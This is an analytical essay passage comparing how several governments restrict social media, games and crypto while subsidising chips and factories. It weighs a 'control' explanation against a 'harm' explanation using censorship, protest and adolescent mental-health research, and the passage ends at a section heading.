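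The Commission responded on 3 June 2026 by proposing a second Chips Act that would do more to raise demand for European chips. Parliament and the Council had not agreed on it by 4 December, when the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, was still urging them to hurry.

### The United States

The US has one severe federal law on social media, and it restricts who can own an app but not how long people can use it. President Biden signed the law against Chinese control of TikTok in April 2024, and it took effect on 19 January 2025, two days after the Supreme Court upheld it. President Trump then postponed enforcement several times while his administration looked for buyers. On 22 January 2026, TikTok's American business passed to a new joint venture, in which the software company Oracle and two investment firms hold 15% each and ByteDance keeps just under 20%.

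Federal law otherwise requires little of social media platforms. Since May 2026 they have had 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images posted without consent. This requirement is the reason for the score of 1. States have gone further, but courts have repeatedly blocked their age limits, as Rumage (2026) notes in *These Countries Are Moving to Ban Social Media for Children*. California's latest law, which its governor signed on 10 September 2026, bars platforms from offering addictive features to under-16s from early 2027.

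The widest American limits on teenagers' use of social media may come from a lawsuit. On 26 August 2026 Meta settled with 47 states for up to $17 billion, according to Think Global Health's *The Rise of Social Media Bans*, and agreed to remove infinite scroll and "like" buttons for teenagers. Social Media Today puts the settlement at $18 billion and lists a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, as well as a default block from midnight to 6 am. In 2011 South Korea closed games to children during the same six hours. The settlement binds only Meta, so it does not change the American score.

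The main new crypto law is the GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on 18 July 2025. It allows only approved companies to issue stablecoins for payments. They must back every dollar of coins with a dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similar assets, and be able to freeze coins when legally ordered to. The act takes effect by 18 January 2027. Exchanges already have to register with the Treasury and get licences from most states. Trump has also ordered the government to keep bitcoin seized from criminals as a national reserve, an endorsement no other government in the table has given.

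The US gives chips the most support of the six. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $52.7 billion, and a tax law signed in July 2025 raised the credit for building chip plants from 25% to 35%. In August 2025 the government converted unpaid grants to Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company. That stake raises the promotion score to 4.

The same tax law ended the credit of up to $7,500 for electric car buyers. The US has also closed its market to new Huawei equipment and, starting with 2027 models, to cars with Chinese connected software.

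### How many countries limit children's social media

Counts of countries that ban social media for children differ because some include laws that have not taken effect. In October 2026, *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026) reported seven countries with bans in place and more than 60 formally exploring restrictions. A September tally by the news agency AFP also came to seven, but it included measures "set to be implemented", according to *Countries move to ban social media for children* (Ayobami, 2026).

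| Status | Countries |
|---|---|
| In force | China (in stages since 2019), Vietnam (December 2024), Australia (December 2025), Brazil and Indonesia (March 2026) |
| Passed or adopted, with a later start | Turkey (expected late 2026), Malaysia (January 2027), United Kingdom (early 2027), United Arab Emirates (around mid-2027) |
| Proposed or in preparation | EU, Austria, Canada, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Norway, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain and others |
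| Struck down | France |

Egypt and Gabon are also among the 11 countries that Perrino lists as having passed or implemented limits, and they are probably why Perrino counts seven countries and the first row has five. Malaysia would also be in that row, but it postponed its ban from June 2026 after companies declined to carry out the identity checks.

Of the five countries with limits in force, only Australia and Indonesia ban children from holding accounts on major platforms. Brazil requires under-16s to link their accounts to a guardian's, and Vietnam has a similar rule. China mostly limits time and content.

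France nearly joined them. Its parliament banned social media for under-15s on 21 July 2026, but the Constitutional Council struck the ban down on 14 August, two and a half weeks before it was to start. Luo (2026) reports in *法国宪法委员会否决15岁以下社媒禁令* that the council accepted the aim but found the ban too broad and its privacy safeguards for age checks inadequate. President Macron wants a revised law by spring 2027, according to Telecompaper's *French court blocks social media ban for under-15s*.

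Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have ruled out or opposed a full ban. Perrino sees a wider preference for rules on how platforms design their services, such as those in the KIDS Act and a Canadian bill.

### What the countries have in common

Nearly all governments support hardware, whatever their political system. One-party Vietnam and democratic South Korea both give chipmakers tax relief. But governments are selective about which hardware they support. The US raised its support for chip plants in the same law that ended its tax credit for electric cars, and Australia subsidizes batteries after letting its car industry close.

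The OECD noted in April 2026 that limits for minors were spreading quickly, particularly across its member countries, but so far they mostly concern social media. Of the six governments, only Vietnam's limits how long children may play games, and South Korea's has abandoned its gaming curfew for minors. China treats games and social media as similar dangers to children, while Australia bans social media for under-16s and subsidises games.

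The six governments use their crypto rules for very different ends, although all score 3 for restriction in the table because they require some form of registration or licence. The EU gives licensed companies access to 27 countries, while Vietnam keeps its trial small and expensive to enter. India allows trading but taxes it so heavily that a trader can owe tax without making a profit. China prohibits the business, while the US government is keeping bitcoin in reserve.

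## The view that states restrict what they cannot control

The six governments in the comparison, like China's, all pay for factories and put some limits on networks of users. On the control view, they treat the two differently because of what officials can do when something goes wrong. Many observers read China's 2021 campaign this way. According to Axios, China experts saw the fines, the blocked share sale and the app removals all as signs of the Party's determination to show technology companies and their wealthy founders who was in charge.

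The argument has five steps.

1. Rulers want to see what people are doing, identify who is responsible, stop it and undo its effects. Without these abilities they have trouble collecting taxes and keeping order, and they may lose power.
2. Factories leave these abilities with the state. A factory occupies a site, needs permits, buys from suppliers who keep records, and usually has few owners.
3. Networks of users weaken these abilities. Users can coordinate within hours, often across borders, and the company that runs the network gains influence over what people believe or where they put their money.
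4. Officials care about losing control for its own sake, apart from any injuries the technology causes.
5. They therefore restrict networks more than factories, even when the measured harm from networks is modest.

Ant is the usual example of influence over money. By mid-2020 its app had helped arrange about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans, and banks and other investors had put up nearly all the money. In *A New Dimension to China's Tech Crackdown?*, Lemert and Runde (2021) report that Beijing saw Ant's high debts and its part in growing consumer debt as a danger to the whole financial system. That is both a worry about control and an ordinary worry about harm, and Ant's case does not show which mattered more.

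The fourth step is the most open to doubt. Without it, the control view only adds political unrest to the harm view's list of harms. The best reason to accept it is that officials who can't stop a technology can't set an upper limit on the damage. Inspectors can close a dangerous plant, so they have some idea of the worst that can happen there, but they have much less idea of what a rumour could lead to. Calling this a small chance of a very large harm would overlook that different people stand to lose, since the fall of a government is a disaster for its ministers whether or not it injures anyone else.

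### Legibility

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott called what officials gain in the second step "legibility", meaning that they can understand a society from records and maps without relying on local people to explain it. Permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers made societies more legible. Before a village had a land register, a tax collector had to ask the villagers who owned each field, and they had good reason to lie. With a register, an official who didn't know the village could work out the tax. Scott argued that states wanted this knowledge to tax people, conscript them and prevent rebellions.

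Factories are easy for a state to monitor almost from the start, because their own managers need to count materials, hours and finished goods. A plant such as SMIC's in Shanghai would also stay in one place for decades. A chat group can form in an evening, has no address, and may have members who use nicknames. A group that shares recipes one day can organise a march the next without changing any settings.

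But people adapt to what officials measure. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an official could count from the street, and Scott describes how peasants responded by building houses with fewer of them. Chinese children do something similar when they play games on a grandparent's account. The state's records include all of their playing time but attribute it to the grandparent.

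Legibility also covers only the first two abilities, seeing and attributing, so a state can gain it without getting better at stopping what it sees. In 2022 Weibo, China's main microblogging site, began showing users' locations to everyone. *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025) reports that the change did not deter critics abroad and made divisions between Chinese regions worse.

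Factories also pose a problem for the control view, because they bring together thousands of people with shared grievances every day. Poland's Solidarity movement, which eventually helped end communist rule there, began in a shipyard in 1980. China's government nonetheless subsidises large plants while forbidding independent trade unions, which suggests that it does not fear every technology that helps people organise. The control view can explain this only if it concerns the links between people, wherever they form, rather than digital technology as such.

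### What Chinese censors remove

The best evidence that Chinese officials fear such links comes from the posts their censors delete. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, the political scientists King, Pan and Roberts (2013) built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could delete them, then repeatedly checked whether each post was still there. They chose 85 topics, from dissidents to a popular video game, collected about 3.7 million posts from the first half of 2011, and analysed a random sample of 127,283.

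The researchers found 87 bursts of online discussion, traced each to a real event, and sorted the events into five types. One type was collective action, which covered protests, crowds, people who had organised them before, and nationalist causes that had led to protests. For each burst, the researchers took the share of posts that censors deleted during it and subtracted the share deleted on the same topic at other times. If censors removed 40% of posts during a burst and 5% otherwise, the difference would be 35 percentage points.

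The average difference was 27 points for collective action, −1 for government policy and −4 for other news, so censors were no stricter than usual when people were arguing about policy.

King and colleagues then compared posts that criticised the state with posts that supported it. During three collective action events, censors removed about 80% of both kinds. On three sensitive subjects that didn't involve protests, including the one-child policy, they removed about 10% of both. The censors left up a post that accused a city's officials of greed and keeping mistresses, but took down one that condemned a bomber in Fuzhou and praised the government's record on the housing demolitions that had angered him.

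After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a rumour spread through Zhejiang province that iodised salt protects people from radiation, and crowds rushed to buy it. The rumour had nothing to do with the government, yet censors removed posts about it at one of the highest rates in the study. They also broke up public discussion of lead poisoning by removing posts from people angry that battery factories had poisoned children. Environmental officials could inspect the factories themselves because each had an address, and they closed hundreds of lead-battery plants that year.

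Pornography and criticism of the censors were exceptions to this pattern, because censors always removed them at high rates, whether or not anyone was likely to protest.

King's team later wrote posts of its own and submitted them to Chinese sites. The two studies agree that collective action worries the government more than criticism does, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*. Other researchers have reached a different result. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) cites two later studies, by Ng and colleagues and by Arefi and colleagues, in which a post's negative tone was the strongest predictor of censorship. (It also credits King and colleagues with finding that criticism leads to censorship, which is the opposite of what they concluded.)

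The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The later studies examined Weibo, while King's team left out services that limit users to very short posts. An angry post about a riot is both negative and about collective action, so censors would delete it under either rule. King's team also studied posts from the first half of 2011, before Xi Jinping became China's leader, and censors may have grown less tolerant of criticism since.

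A more serious limitation here is that King and colleagues studied how the state chooses which posts to censor on a technology it already allows, not why it limits one technology and subsidises another. Their results give little support for extending the argument to games. The release of a popular video game set off one of the bursts of posts that attracted the least extra censorship. Games can be used for protest. In 2020, Hong Kong activists staged demonstrations inside *Animal Crossing*, a game about life on an island, and Chinese online shops stopped selling it within days. But that was an unusual case, and the curfew on minors covers every online game, including those never used for protest.

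### Whether networks weaken governments

Officials might fear social networks without good reason. Comparing cities would not show whether the networks cause protests, because a young, lively city may have more social media users and more protests even if neither causes the other. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) avoided this problem in *Social Media and Protest Participation* by using the history of VK, Russia's largest social network.

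Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and invited students there to join. They drew in friends and relatives from their home towns. Towns that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years than just before or after still had more VK users in 2011. The economists used this chance variation to isolate VK's effect on protests across 625 cities. They estimated that a 10% increase in a city's VK users raised the chance of a protest there by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19% in December 2011, on the first weekend after a parliamentary election marred by fraud.

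Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) corrected these numbers in *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"* because they had used wrong coordinates for 58 cities. With the right ones, each city's distance from Moscow and its distance from Saint Petersburg became almost interchangeable, and the calculation, which included both, could no longer detect a clear link between student numbers and VK users. The economists restored the link by replacing straight-line distances with driving distances. In the corrected results, a 10% increase in VK users raises the probability of a protest by about 4.3 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 1.6 to 11.6, and the number of protesters by about 18%. These results call for some caution because the economists chose driving distances after finding the error. Still, using only one of the two distances gives similar results,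 and the direct relationship between student numbers and protests hardly changed.

VK seems to have had this effect by helping people who were already unhappy find each other and agree on a time and place. Cities whose users were divided between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, even though people discussed the electoral fraud on both. Cities with more VK users voted for the government slightly more, if anything, and weeks before the election their residents were less likely to say they would join a protest, so opinion polls alone would not have warned the government.

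Something similar happened in China under much heavier censorship. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, used 13.2 billion microblog posts to measure how closely cities were connected between 2009 and 2017. They found that social media helped protests and strikes spread from city to city and from one cause to another, for example from corruption to the environment. It also made simultaneous protests in many cities much more likely. Local officials can usually handle a protest in one town, but protests in thirty cities at once are a problem for the national leadership.

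Networks can also reduce support for a government without any protest. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) combined Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries with records of when 3G, the first mobile service fast enough for social media, reached each of 2,232 regions. They compared how opinion changed in regions that gained coverage at different times. As a check, they used lightning, which damages equipment and so delays network construction for reasons unrelated to politics.

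In the average region, 39% of people gained access to 3G between 2008 and 2017, and confidence in the national government fell by 2.5 percentage points from an average of 51%. The older 2G phones, which could do little more than send texts, had no such effect. 3G also did not reduce confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet.

Guriev and colleagues found the drop in confidence only where governments did not censor the internet. That gives rulers a selfish reason to censor. It also means that a government that already censors can build mobile networks without the same loss of confidence, as China has done on an enormous scale.

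These studies support the third step of the argument, but they don't show that fear of protest led any government to limit games or livestreams.

### Central servers

Several facts in the Chinese record count against this view, because a platform can be easier to control than a factory. A platform runs on a company's servers, the company can lose its licence, and an engineer can remove a feature for every user in the country at once, faster than anyone could reorganise a thousand workshops.

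King and colleagues describe how China uses this advantage. Officials can fine or close websites that fail to censor, and a site may employ up to 1,000 censors of its own. Most deletions happen within 24 hours of posting. The state can also use social media to detect unrest. *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2017) identified millions of Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 about protests, which helped to predict events. *Social media and traditional media in China*, a Stockholm University research summary, concludes that such findings challenge the popular belief that an authoritarian government would relentlessly censor or even ban social media.

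Defenders of the control view can reasonably answer that a state must act faster to control social media than to control industry. A government can take six months to close a polluting factory and still achieve most of what it wanted, but if it takes 24 hours to delete the announcement of a march, the march may already have happened. Protests spread between Chinese cities despite the censors, so the state could stop things on social media but often acted too slowly.

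But this answer changes the argument by making controllability depend on who runs the servers and how quickly they obey, and a government can alter both. China blocks Facebook and allowed RenRen, a close copy. In Russia, owners friendly to the Kremlin took full control of VK in 2014, and Durov left, saying he had refused to give the security service data on Ukrainian protest organisers. Neither government had to do without social networks. Banning a popular platform can even provoke the protests officials fear, as happened in Nepal in 2025.

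The control view explains rather well why authoritarian governments prefer domestic platforms with obedient owners, but less well why China still limits games and livestreams run by domestic companies that already obey the government.

### Democracies

Australia has barred under-16s from ten major platforms, though its government has little reason to fear a revolution. If the control view is about avoiding revolts, it cannot explain the ban.

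One reply is that democratic leaders can lose power in elections. Guriev and colleagues examined 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies. In the average region, the spread of 3G over a decade cut the governing party's share of the vote by 4.7 percentage points. Populist opposition parties gained votes, but other opposition parties did not. Governing parties lost votes even when they were populist. A European prime minister could reasonably see social media as a threat.

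But that fear doesn't explain the restrictions. Australians under 16 cannot vote, and their parents can still criticise the government on Facebook. A prime minister trying to protect the governing party would be unlikely to start by restricting 14-year-olds. Denmark's planned age limit is even harder to explain this way, because Guriev and colleagues found that 3G increased approval of the least corrupt governments, and they name Denmark's as an example.

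India is a democracy whose restrictions fit this view better. Officials there often cut off mobile internet in areas where they expect unrest, and in the state of Manipur in 2023 they did so for more than four months. A shutdown affects adults as well as children, starts when trouble starts, and disables the means of organising, as we would expect if officials were mainly worried about control. Age limits in Australia and Denmark have none of these features, so the same explanation is unlikely to apply to them.

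### What would count against the view

The control view is too easy to defend. In July 2021 China barred companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects. Lemert and Runde report ordinary motives for the ban, such as relieving parents of cost and stress and encouraging them to have more children. A defender of the control view could still say that tutoring companies had gained private influence over young minds. Lemert and Runde add that the food-delivery company Meituan had to raise its workers' wages. If fear of losing control explains both a tutoring ban and a pay rise for couriers, it can explain anything a government does to a business, which makes it uninformative as an explanation.

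The view that states restrict what they cannot control becomes circular if we treat a restriction as evidence that officials feared losing control. We need to judge how controllable officials think a technology is before they restrict it, based on what they say and what their systems can do. Several observations would then count against the view.

If officials restrict games because they can't see or stop players, they should relax the limits once they can. China instead tightened its limit on minors' play in August 2021, after it had built its real-name system. A defender of the view may answer, correctly, that the system made a stricter limit possible, but China's reason for wanting one would still need another explanation.

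Restrictions that leave people's ability to organise untouched would also count against this view. The gaming curfew is again a problem, since Chinese adults can still talk to each other inside online games at any hour. So is the decision to leave suitable offline games to families. Offline games are harder for the state to monitor than online ones, so if officials restricted whatever they couldn't control, they would have restricted these first. One could reasonably reply that offline players can't coordinate, but then the explanation depends on the ability to coordinate, which the curfew does little to limit.

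A third kind of evidence against the view would be a government that treats two equally harmful and equally productive technologies the same even though it can control only one of them. Such pairs are hard to find. The closest examples are drones, connected cars and crypto, which officials may find hard to control for reasons that have little to do with their economic value. If the view is right, we should also see governments promoting digital technologies that increase their power to monitor and stop people, especially AI surveillance. It would be strong evidence against the view if a government that feared losing control rejected such tools when neither courts nor voters prevented it from using them.

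## The view that states restrict what does most harm

The harm view holds that governments limit persuasive technologies because they harm people, above all children, and that officials are sincere when they say so. When China's press administration limited children's gaming, it cited schoolwork, health and weak self-control, not protests. The Australian government defended its age limit for social media in similar terms.

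Defenders of the harm view have to explain why governments subsidise cars and factories, which also injure people. They can answer that governments have already dealt with those dangers in other ways. If a metal press can crush a worker's hand, the government can require a guard, send inspectors to check that it is in place, and let injured workers claim compensation. There is then little reason to ban the press. These measures work because the danger lies in the machine, the factory owner can fix it, and a crushed hand is easy to prove in court.

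A social media feed does its harm differently. When a 13-year-old watches videos until two in the morning, the feed has worked as its designers intended, and the child has chosen to keep watching. The result may be a low mood or a bad day at school, but either could have many causes, so an inspector would not know what to measure. A government can tell adults, but not children, that they made their own choice. Most countries also forbid children to gamble or buy alcohol. On this argument, an age limit is crude but is one of the few measures that address the problem. *Safeguarding youth in the smartphone era* criticizes the "vast gulf" between the protection children get offline and online, which age limits would help to close.

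Even adults' choices may be a poor guide to what is good for them. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) describes a study in which the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok for a month. The average answer was $59, which suggests they valued it. But they would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to leave it. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. Many students apparently used the apps because everyone else did. A warning label would not help them, and quitting alone would cut them off from their friends, but a rule that applied to everyone might leave them better off.

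The argument that ordinary safety law can't be applied to these products is weaker now than it was in 2021. According to CORDIS's *Are social media bans the best solution?*, an American jury found Meta and Google liable in March 2026 for intentionally nurturing a teenager's addiction. Meta settled with 47 states that August. The EU's proposed KIDS Act would set design rules for feeds, much as older laws do for machines. If the harm view is right and such measures work, governments will rely on them more and on bans less.

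### How much harm social media does

The best-known case against social media comes from Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, whose 2024 book *The Anxious Generation* called for a minimum age of 16. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that social media is not safe for adolescents now. They separate this claim from another that people often confuse with it, that social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression during the 2010s. They accept the second claim too, but less confidently.

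Surveys consistently find that heavy users of social media have worse mental health. In a British study of 10,904 14-year-olds that Haidt and Rausch cite, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than one. Unhappy teenagers may use their phones more, so it helps to follow the same people over time. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* did this with 1,195 students in Melbourne. High depressive symptoms a year later were about six percentage points more common among students who used social media for more than two hours a day than among those who used it for less than one. The risk was greatest at ages 12 and 13.

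Experiments are better evidence of cause, because researchers choose at random who cuts down on social media. Haidt and Rausch rely on a review of 32 experiments with 5,544 participants, in which cutting down reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. An improvement of 0.2 standard deviations would move a typical person past about eight of 100 others ranked by mood. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten experiments and found a reduction in depression of 0.25. The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 and found an effect of only 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

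Haidt and Rausch object that Ferguson mixed very different experiments. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, perhaps from something like withdrawal, while longer breaks made them feel better by about 0.16.

Haidt and Rausch argue that even a small average effect matters, because it pushes many people past the threshold for illness. They use a wellbeing questionnaire with an average score of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. About 7.7% of people would score below 41. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, the average gain in wellbeing from the experiments, that share would fall by roughly a third, to about 5%.

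The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that everyone gains equally, including people already close to depression, and that the gains last. People in these experiments also know whether they have cut down, so some of the improvement may come from expecting to feel better.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, thinks Haidt has cause and effect reversed. In her *Nature* review of his book, she argued that when studies find a link over time, it is because young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited do not support this, and that in a large American study, increases in social media use preceded increases in depression. They accept that some studies find effects in both directions.

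Odgers's strongest objection is that researchers left the young people whom the bans cover out of the experiments on restricting social media. Lind, Schueller and Odgers (2026) found this gap when they reviewed the experiments in *We don't know how social media bans will affect youth*. There were 40 such experiments, according to ScienceBlog, and none included anyone under 16. The effects might be larger at 13, as the Melbourne study suggests, or smaller, but nobody has measured them.

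Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, takes a similar position. She told the Science Media Centre that she knew of no high-quality study that had tested the effects of removing or substantially reducing social media use among healthy under-18s. She is helping to run a trial in Bradford that may provide this evidence.

Orben and the Oxford psychologist Andrew Przybylski also produced the best-known evidence that the average effect is tiny. Their 2019 study of more than 350,000 adolescents found that digital technology use explained 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, about as much as eating potatoes did, according to Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media*. That equals a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and Rausch complain that such figures mix social media with other screen use, girls with boys, and depression with vaguer kinds of unhappiness. In another widely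 cited review, social media use had a correlation of 0.01 with a broad measure of wellbeing, but 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety.

Haidt's claims about the past are less well supported. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) point out in the *Executive summary* of the World Happiness Report that young people outside North America and Western Europe have not become less happy relative to adults, even though social media is equally common there. If social media alone explained the decline, it should have appeared in other regions too.

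Overall, the evidence suggests that heavy use harms some adolescents and that the average effect is probably small, but averages can obscure severe cases. *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children*, a report that Orben led for the British government's science and technology department (DSIT), distinguishes harm to individuals from the effect on a whole population. Haidt and Rausch report that in an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. A minister could want to stop such advances without knowing the average effect on mood.

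The dispute over policy is partly about how much harm a wrong decision would do. Haidt and Rausch argue that if governments restrict social media and it turns out to be safe, children will merely have waited until 16, whereas if governments do nothing and it is harmful, millions will suffer. Odgers thinks a ban would do more harm than making children wait. She says in an article by the UCI School of Social Ecology that some teenagers go online to escape adults who are harming them offline. In *Why I Changed My Mind About Age-Gating and Social Media Bans*, she warns that checking everyone's age creates new ways to monitor people and leak their data.

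Neither side is neutral. Haidt and Rausch describe their essay as the case for the prosecution. Paloma Llaneza, a technology lawyer, pointed out to Science Media Centre Spain that Odgers sits on an advisory committee for YouTube. Official bodies disagree as well. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescents and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped. A government that has already decided what to do can therefore find a respectable report to support its decision.

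### Games and crypto

The World Health Organization recognised gaming disorder as an illness in 2019. A person has it if they can't control their gaming, put it before other activities and keep playing despite the damage, normally for at least a year. A 2021 review of 53 studies from 17 countries estimated that about 3% of people have it, or about 2% counting only the studies with better samples.

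Games seem to do little harm to most players. When new consoles were scarce in Japan between 2020 and 2022, shops sold them by lottery, which gave researchers a natural experiment. People who won the chance to buy a console had less psychological distress afterwards than people who lost.

China's gaming curfew covers every minor to protect the few who play compulsively. That could be reasonable if officials can't tell in advance which minors those are. But the evidence that games cause harm is weaker than the evidence that social media does. Australia restricts social media and leaves games mostly alone, which fits the evidence better than China's especially tight limit on games.

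Crypto losses are easier to count. Americans reported losing $9.3 billion to fraud involving crypto in 2024, according to the FBI, and people over 60 lost $2.8 billion of it. Investors who aren't defrauded often lose money too. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, estimated that about three-quarters of people who used crypto trading apps between 2015 and 2022 had probably lost money on bitcoin. The collapse of the stablecoin TerraUSD and its sister coin Luna in May 2022 wiped out about $40 billion in market value.

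These sums overstate the harm to society, because one trader's loss is often another's gain, which is not true of an injury. They also don't fit the harm view well. Most of the victims are adults, yet China restricts crypto more strictly than games. Bitcoin is also the same everywhere, so its dangers can't explain why China bans crypto business while the US government keeps bitcoin in reserve.

### Comparing the harm with the limits

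The simplest form of the harm view predicts that the most damaging technologies face the strictest limits, but they don't. The World Health Organization estimates that road crashes killed 1.19 million people in 2021. The International Labour Organization puts work-related deaths at about 2.9 million a year, including 330,000 from accidents. Air pollution kills nearly 7 million people a year, though much of that pollution comes from cooking fires and dust rather than factories and vehicles.

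Nobody has a comparable death toll for social media, but the international Global Burden of Disease study allows a rough comparison because it measures the harm from hundreds of illnesses and injuries in lost years of healthy life. For 2019, it attributes about 213 million lost years to air pollution, 73 million to road injuries, and 47 million to depression from all causes and at all ages. Even if social media caused every case of depression, it would therefore account for fewer lost years than road injuries. Adding every case of anxiety would make the two totals roughly equal.

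The comparison leaves out lost sleep, sexual exploitation and any damage to politics, but the gap is still too wide for total harm to explain why governments subsidise cars and restrict feeds.

Defenders of the harm view can use the argument about safety rules to say that the remaining road deaths are those ordinary regulation can't prevent without unacceptable burdens. This is plausible in Norway, where roads are very safe, but less so in low- and middle-income countries, which have about nine in ten road deaths and often enforce their traffic laws badly. India recorded about 173,000 road deaths in 2023, yet it subsidises electric vehicles, while it banned games played for money partly because of suicides and financial losses. If governments resorted to bans wherever ordinary rules failed, India would restrict cars much more.

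The table lists eight technologies with their restriction scores in China and ranks them by harm, with 1 the most harmful. It illustrates what would have to change for the harm view to explain the restrictions better. The harm ranks are rough judgements, and they refer to harm worldwide because China's own limits may have reduced the harm there.

| Technology | China's restriction score | Total harm | Harm minus benefits | Harm to children |
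|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto | 4 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Cars | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Coal power | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Social media | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Online games | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Livestreaming | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Factory machinery | 1 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Chips | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Rank correlation with restriction** | | **0.15** | **0.87** | **0.45** |

The rank correlation in the last row would be 1 if the most harmful technologies were always the most restricted, and 0 if there were no relationship. Technologies with the same score share an average rank. For total harm, the correlation is 0.15, which is close to 0. It rises only to 0.25 if social media and factory machinery swap places in the harm ranking, as one could argue they should because social media does more harm.

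Subtracting benefits raises the correlation to 0.87. Cars and machines do a lot of damage but are also extremely useful, while crypto offers most people little besides a chance to speculate. The order of the five technologies that score 3 makes no difference, as long as crypto comes first and machinery and chips come last.

Social media is the hardest to rank because its benefits depend on which of its users' answers we believe. Sunstein describes an experiment in which the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave for four weeks. They became happier and less anxious, by 25 to 40% of what therapy typically achieves. Yet they still wanted about $86 to stay away for another month, slightly less than the $100 they had first asked for. If $86 is a fair measure of what Facebook is worth to them, social media has enormous benefits and belongs at the bottom of the list,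 which would lower the correlation to 0.67. Sunstein doubts that it is, because people may have stuck close to their first answer. But he also notes that those who left knew less about politics afterwards, and that people may value such knowledge even if it doesn't make them happy.

Subtracting benefits from harms helps the harm view less than it seems to. Most of the benefits of cars, machines and chips are economic, and the production view already uses economic usefulness to explain why states treat technologies differently. A ranking by economic usefulness alone might explain the difference just as well.

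Counting only harm to children gives a correlation of 0.45, which rises to 0.79 among the other seven technologies when crypto is excluded. Road crashes are the leading cause of death among people aged 5 to 29, and China bars anyone under 18 from driving a car, which is stricter than limiting them to three hours of games a week. So the harm view explains rules about children fairly well, but it is a poor explanation of rules about everyone else. Coal smoke is an exception even for children, because it damages their lungs whatever age limits a government sets.

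### Unequal rules for similar dangers

Governments are inconsistent about danger in general, not only about digital technology. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States and calculated the cost of each per year of life saved. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins.

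At those medians, saving a year of life by controlling toxins costs 58 times as much as saving one by preventing injuries. The spread in costs partly reflects measures that nobody carried out. But in 1996 Tengs and the policy analyst John Graham examined 185 of the measures and estimated that the country could have saved about twice as many years of life for the same money. If officials made rules stricter in proportion to harm, moving money between measures should have gained much less.

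Governments also sometimes impose very expensive rules on factories to control toxins, particularly chemicals that people can't see. This complicates the idea that they go easy on industry.

Comparing how different countries regulate the same risk avoids having to weigh one danger against another. *The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014) summarises a 2011 book of the same name, edited by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener and colleagues. For the book, researchers listed 2,878 risks that people had worried about between 1970 and 2004, drew 100 at random, and scored how early and how strictly the United States and Europe had regulated each. The US was more cautious about 36 and Europe about 31. They were equal on 21, including semiconductor manufacturing and television, and the researchers could not score the other 12.

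The regulation of beef shows how selective governments' caution could be. Europe banned growth hormones in cattle in the 1980s, before the science was settled, while American regulators considered them safe. Yet the US acted earlier and for longer against mad cow disease. It turned away blood donors who had spent more than three months in Britain between 1980 and 1996, although no study had yet shown that people could catch the human form of the disease from blood.

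Differences like these can be sensible. Americans had less to lose than the British from a ban on British beef, and a country with many diesel cars has more reason to worry about diesel fumes. In *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, Wiener and Rogers (2002) tested whether the pattern arises because each government fits its rules to its own circumstances. They also tested four explanations based on political systems, perceptions of risk, trade protection and law. None of the five fully explained the pattern.

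The political scientist David Vogel sees a clearer trend. He argues in *The politics of precaution* that American rules were stricter from 1960 to 1990 and that European rules have been stricter since. Wiener's random sample makes this doubtful as a general claim, because Vogel relied on a few famous cases. But if Vogel is right, the trend also counts against the harm view, because the US and Europe swapped places without a matching change in the dangers they faced.

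None of this research covered social media, and comparing two governments on one risk can't show whether either treats big risks more strictly than small ones. It does show that governments can respond very differently to dangers of the same size.

### What people fear

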